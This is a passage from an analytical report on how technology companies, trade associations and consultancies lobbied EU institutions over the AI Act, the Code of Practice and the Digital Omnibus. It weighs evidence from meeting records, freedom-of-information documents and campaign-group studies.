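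After the first league table, the two groups complained to the register's Secretariat about suspicious entries. The Secretariat concluded that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending. Nestlé, for example, added €850,000 to its figure. The resulting corrections totalled €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million was additions. The rest came from registrants that reduced their figures or whose entries disappeared from the register.

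Measured in money, the complaint mostly exposed over-reporting, but this does not show that under-reporting is rare. An unknown company that declares several million euros stands out in a list of the largest spenders, while a large company that declares too little is hidden among thousands of ordinary entries. The groups removed 16 of 189 entries from the 2026 table because the budgets seemed too high, and they believe the remaining total is still an underestimate. None of the doubtful entries that LobbyControl describes in detail belongs to an AI developer.

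The groups want a legally binding register with sanctions such as fines, which the current voluntary system does not allow. They also want more staff to check entries and a lobbying budget from every registrant, including non-commercial ones. Fines would give companies a stronger reason to declare all their consultancies, but more precise totals would require exact amounts or narrower bands, because Rud Pedersen could comply fully with the current bands and still leave a range of €3.5 million.

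Technology companies have said little in public about the spending figures. Kroet asked Meta, Microsoft and Apple for comment on the 2025 study, but the article contains no reply.

The Council has agreed its position on a draft transparency law that covers lobbying on behalf of non-EU governments. The law would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic merely because they are American, or to a Brussels consultancy merely because it worked for them.

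## What meetings, documents and interviews show about influence on the AI Act

Campaigners and journalists have documented in detail what AI companies asked EU officials to change in the AI Act, and some of those changes followed. They have found much less about hired consultancies. Most of the lobbying they traced came from the companies' own staff and from trade associations, and the best evidence on consultancies' undisclosed clients concerns a different law.

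### Early lobbying over general-purpose AI

The earliest of these investigations is *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a Corporate Europe Observatory report published in February 2023, before the Parliament had agreed its position. It draws on documents from freedom-of-information requests to the Commission and to Sweden's EU representation, interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, and MEPs' published records of lobby meetings.

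The main dispute was over who should bear the Act's duties when one company builds a general-purpose model and another uses it for something risky, such as screening job applicants. Google and Microsoft wanted the company using the model to bear them. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council left the detailed rules for the Commission to write later. Schyns considers this a win for the companies but concedes that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying worked.

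Schyns describes covert lobbying through trade associations rather than consultancies. BSA, a software association that Microsoft created, promoted a letter against regulating general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, said large companies had asked some firms in its network to sign it. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small companies. Google and Meta did not respond to Schyns's findings, and Microsoft declined to comment.

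In June 2023 TIME published documents on OpenAI, also obtained through freedom-of-information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. It also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed AI systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work.

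The text that the Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. It also contained an exemption close to another of OpenAI's requests, for systems that merely assist human decisions. This text was the Parliament's negotiating position, though Perrigo calls it final, and six months of negotiation followed. OpenAI replied that it had provided the paper at EU policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

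OpenAI appears to have done this lobbying itself. Three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, and an employee demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to officials in March 2023. Perrigo mentions no consultancy, although a consultant could have advised on the paper without appearing in the records.

### Who met lawmakers in 2023

The most widely quoted figures on access come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (November 2023). The table shows its counts beside Schyns's earlier count.

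| Officials | Period | Meetings on AI | With companies and trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs | 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) |
| MEPs | 2023, to 12 October | 277 | 185 (67%) |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, before the November report | 97 | 84 (87%) |

Corporate Europe Observatory rounds the last two shares down to 66% and 86%. Both cover only part of 2023 and miss the final weeks before the political agreement in December. In its press release *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act*, the group describes the 66% as meetings on the AI Act, but its search of MEPs' records included any meeting whose title or related file mentioned AI.

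The Parliament's data are also incomplete. Schyns explains that only the MEPs who handled the Act for their political groups had to report meetings, and some did so only after Schyns's organisation contacted them. Assistants did not have to report any. The organisation sorted lobbyists into companies, trade associations, civil society, researchers and public bodies, with no category for consultancies. None of the ten lobbying organisations with the most meetings in Schyns's count was a consultancy. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

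Lobbying of MEPs peaked in March 2023, with 67 meetings. That month the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The Parliament later chose lighter duties for "foundation models", which developers can adapt to many uses.

Documents from the Swedish government show how detailed the companies' requests became. Meta sent member states a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the three institutions' versions. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft argued for rules on only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for those models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That seems likely, but the paper does not show who supplied it. Consultancies sell this kind of information, and trade associations sell it to their members.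 Microsoft could also have heard it directly from its own contacts.

*Byte by byte* mentions hired consultants only in relation to technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. An anonymous participant in standard-setting said a company might have one employee in a group and "six or seven consultants", who do not have to disclose their clients. This is one person's account, and such consultants may be engineers rather than lobbyists.

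### Undisclosed clients at the Digital Markets Act workshops

The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, treat competitors and users. Many of the companies and consultancies that lobby on it also lobby on the AI Act. In March 2024 the Commission held public workshops on how the gatekeepers planned to comply, and asked everyone who registered to disclose any affiliation with a gatekeeper.

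Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO obtained the list of nearly 4,000 registrations and checked it against known links. In their October 2024 study, about one in five registered participants had a connection to a gatekeeper, or 26% if the gatekeepers' own employees are included. Of the 53 lobby firms on the list, 22 were lobbying for gatekeepers, and none of the 53 disclosed an affiliation.

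The study also covers two consultancies that worked for AI developers in Brussels. FleishmanHillard represented Meta and Amazon, and Flint lobbied for Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The study links Flint's contracts to competition and the digital economy, and FleishmanHillard's work for Amazon to subjects including the Digital Markets Act, but it does not connect either firm to the AI Act.

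"Undisclosed" here means that a firm left the client off the workshop form. The firm may still have named the client in the Transparency Register, and the groups want future forms to include a register number so that officials can check. Some of the links between consultancies and clients may have been out of date. The study counts Kreab among Alphabet's consultancies, but Kreab declared Google as a client only for 2023.

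Google paid another consultancy, Shearwater Global, both directly and through a law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Someone who searched only for contracts between Google and lobby firms could miss the payments made through the law firm.

Commission officials told the researchers that they used the affiliation answers to balance in-person attendance and mostly took the answers at face value. Consultants could take part only online. The study gives examples of a trade association and a think tank with gatekeeper funding that spoke up at the workshops, but none of a consultancy doing so.

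### Access to the Code of Practice

For their April 2025 investigation of the Code, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed participants and obtained confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that developers of general-purpose models could attend dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while about 350 other organisations could not. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft.

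Meeting developers separately made practical sense, since the Code would apply to them and needed their signatures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the researchers that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

The lobby papers provide the closest match between a request and a change. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made that change. It also softened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts" after both companies objected to stricter wording.

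Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. When the Commission published the final Code in July, EU officials again denied that industry pressure had weakened it, Dawn reported. The groups' April findings concern the drafts, so they can't show how the final text compares.

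The investigation names three organisations that worked on the Code for the Commission, but does not identify any consultancy that lobbied on it for a developer.

### The Commission's own contractors

The Commission hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support its AI Office during the drafting of the Code. Their job differed from a lobbying consultancy's. Insiders told the campaign groups that the contractors managed contacts with participants, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments that fed into the drafting. The thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code itself.

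In June 2025 the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups argued Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS, according to the April investigation.

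The Commission's tender barred contractors with conflicting interests that could harm their work. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that ties to technology companies are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could be problematic from a democratic point of view, but not illegal. A contractor that summarises hundreds of comments could favour some over others, but the groups give no example of this.

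The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published in April. By June, the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions either, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Regnier's denial covered access to the drafting but not the contractors. Wavestone cited its clients' privacy and did not address the alleged conflict. Intellera and CEPS did not respond. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman opened an inquiry or reached a decision.

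The European Ombudsman (2023) reports that, in an earlier case, the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased. In a later case, the European Ombudsman (2026) found in November 2026 no maladministration in how the Commission ensures transparency in the adoption of AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had brought that complaint as well as the one over the Code, but the standards complaint did not concern Wavestone, Intellera or CEPS.

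### The Digital Omnibus compared with industry requests

In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals, article by article, with companies' and trade associations' consultation responses and papers to governments. Their report, *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), quotes individual companies and four technology trade associations (CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council), but no hired consultancy.

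| Subject | Industry request | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data for AI training | Confirm "legitimate interest" as a legal basis (CCIA, DigitalEurope) | A new GDPR article to that effect |
| Public registration of systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | Remove the duty (DigitalEurope, Dot Europe) | Removed |
| Rules for high-risk AI | Wait at least 12 months after standards are ready (DigitalEurope) | A delay of almost a year and a half |
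| People's requests for their own data | Allow refusal if the effort is disproportionate (Google) | Allow refusal if the person abuses the right |

The proposals on AI training and registration closely match what lobbyists had asked for. The last proposal matches less closely, because Google wanted a test based on the company's effort and the Commission chose one based on the person's motives. The German government had also lobbied for limits on these requests from individuals. The groups themselves believe that insurers' lobbying was decisive for another change, looser rules for automated decisions.

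The Business and Human Rights Centre's page *EU*, which collects replies to such allegations, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. Several other companies and associations rejected claims in Corporate Europe Observatory's February report, but that report was about a different proposal, the Digital Fairness Act. The January analysis includes no reply from the Commission.

### From access to influence

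The campaign groups often claim more than their evidence supports. In December 2023 France, Germany and Italy were resisting rules for foundation models, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributed their resistance to "Big Tech's intense lobbying". But France also wanted to build up its own AI industry, with Mistral as its main hope. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, writes that Cédric O, a former French minister in charge of Mistral's EU relations, played a key role in the French government's opposition. If he is right, Mistral may have influenced the French government more than Google or Microsoft did.

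*Trojan horses*, a report by LobbyControl, Observatoire des multinationales and Corporate Europe Observatory, answers that two European developers, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, worked towards the same end as the American companies. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was an investor. But Mistral would have had to comply with the rules, so it had its own reason to oppose them.

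The large companies also lost some important arguments. Microsoft wanted no section on general-purpose AI, but the Act has a chapter on it. Google and Microsoft asked negotiators in 2023 to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the Act requires developers to give details of the content they used. Lobbying may still have made these duties lighter.

Meeting counts can't show how much difference the lobbying made. They show that companies had far more access than civil society groups, but they group all companies and associations together, including some that disagreed with Google. The European Digital SME Alliance, for example, would count as a trade association even though it saw no benefit for small firms in exempting general-purpose AI. The peak in meetings in March 2023 is also ambiguous, because companies would rush to meet MEPs after an unwelcome proposal whether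 or not the meetings changed anyone's mind.

The identical wording on discrimination is stronger evidence of influence, because Google and Microsoft requested a specific change and the next draft included it. The wording shows that the two companies coordinated or used a common source, which could have been a trade association, a consultancy or one of the companies themselves. The papers do not identify the source. To show that the companies caused the change, one would need to know who else asked for it and why the drafters agreed.

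A consultancy's role is even harder to see in meeting records, which rarely name the client. The record of Rud Pedersen's March 2024 meeting on the AI Act, for example, does not name one. If a consultancy arranges a meeting and the client's staff attend, the record may name only the client. Many contacts leave no record. One parliamentary assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants, because assistants "do the drafting".
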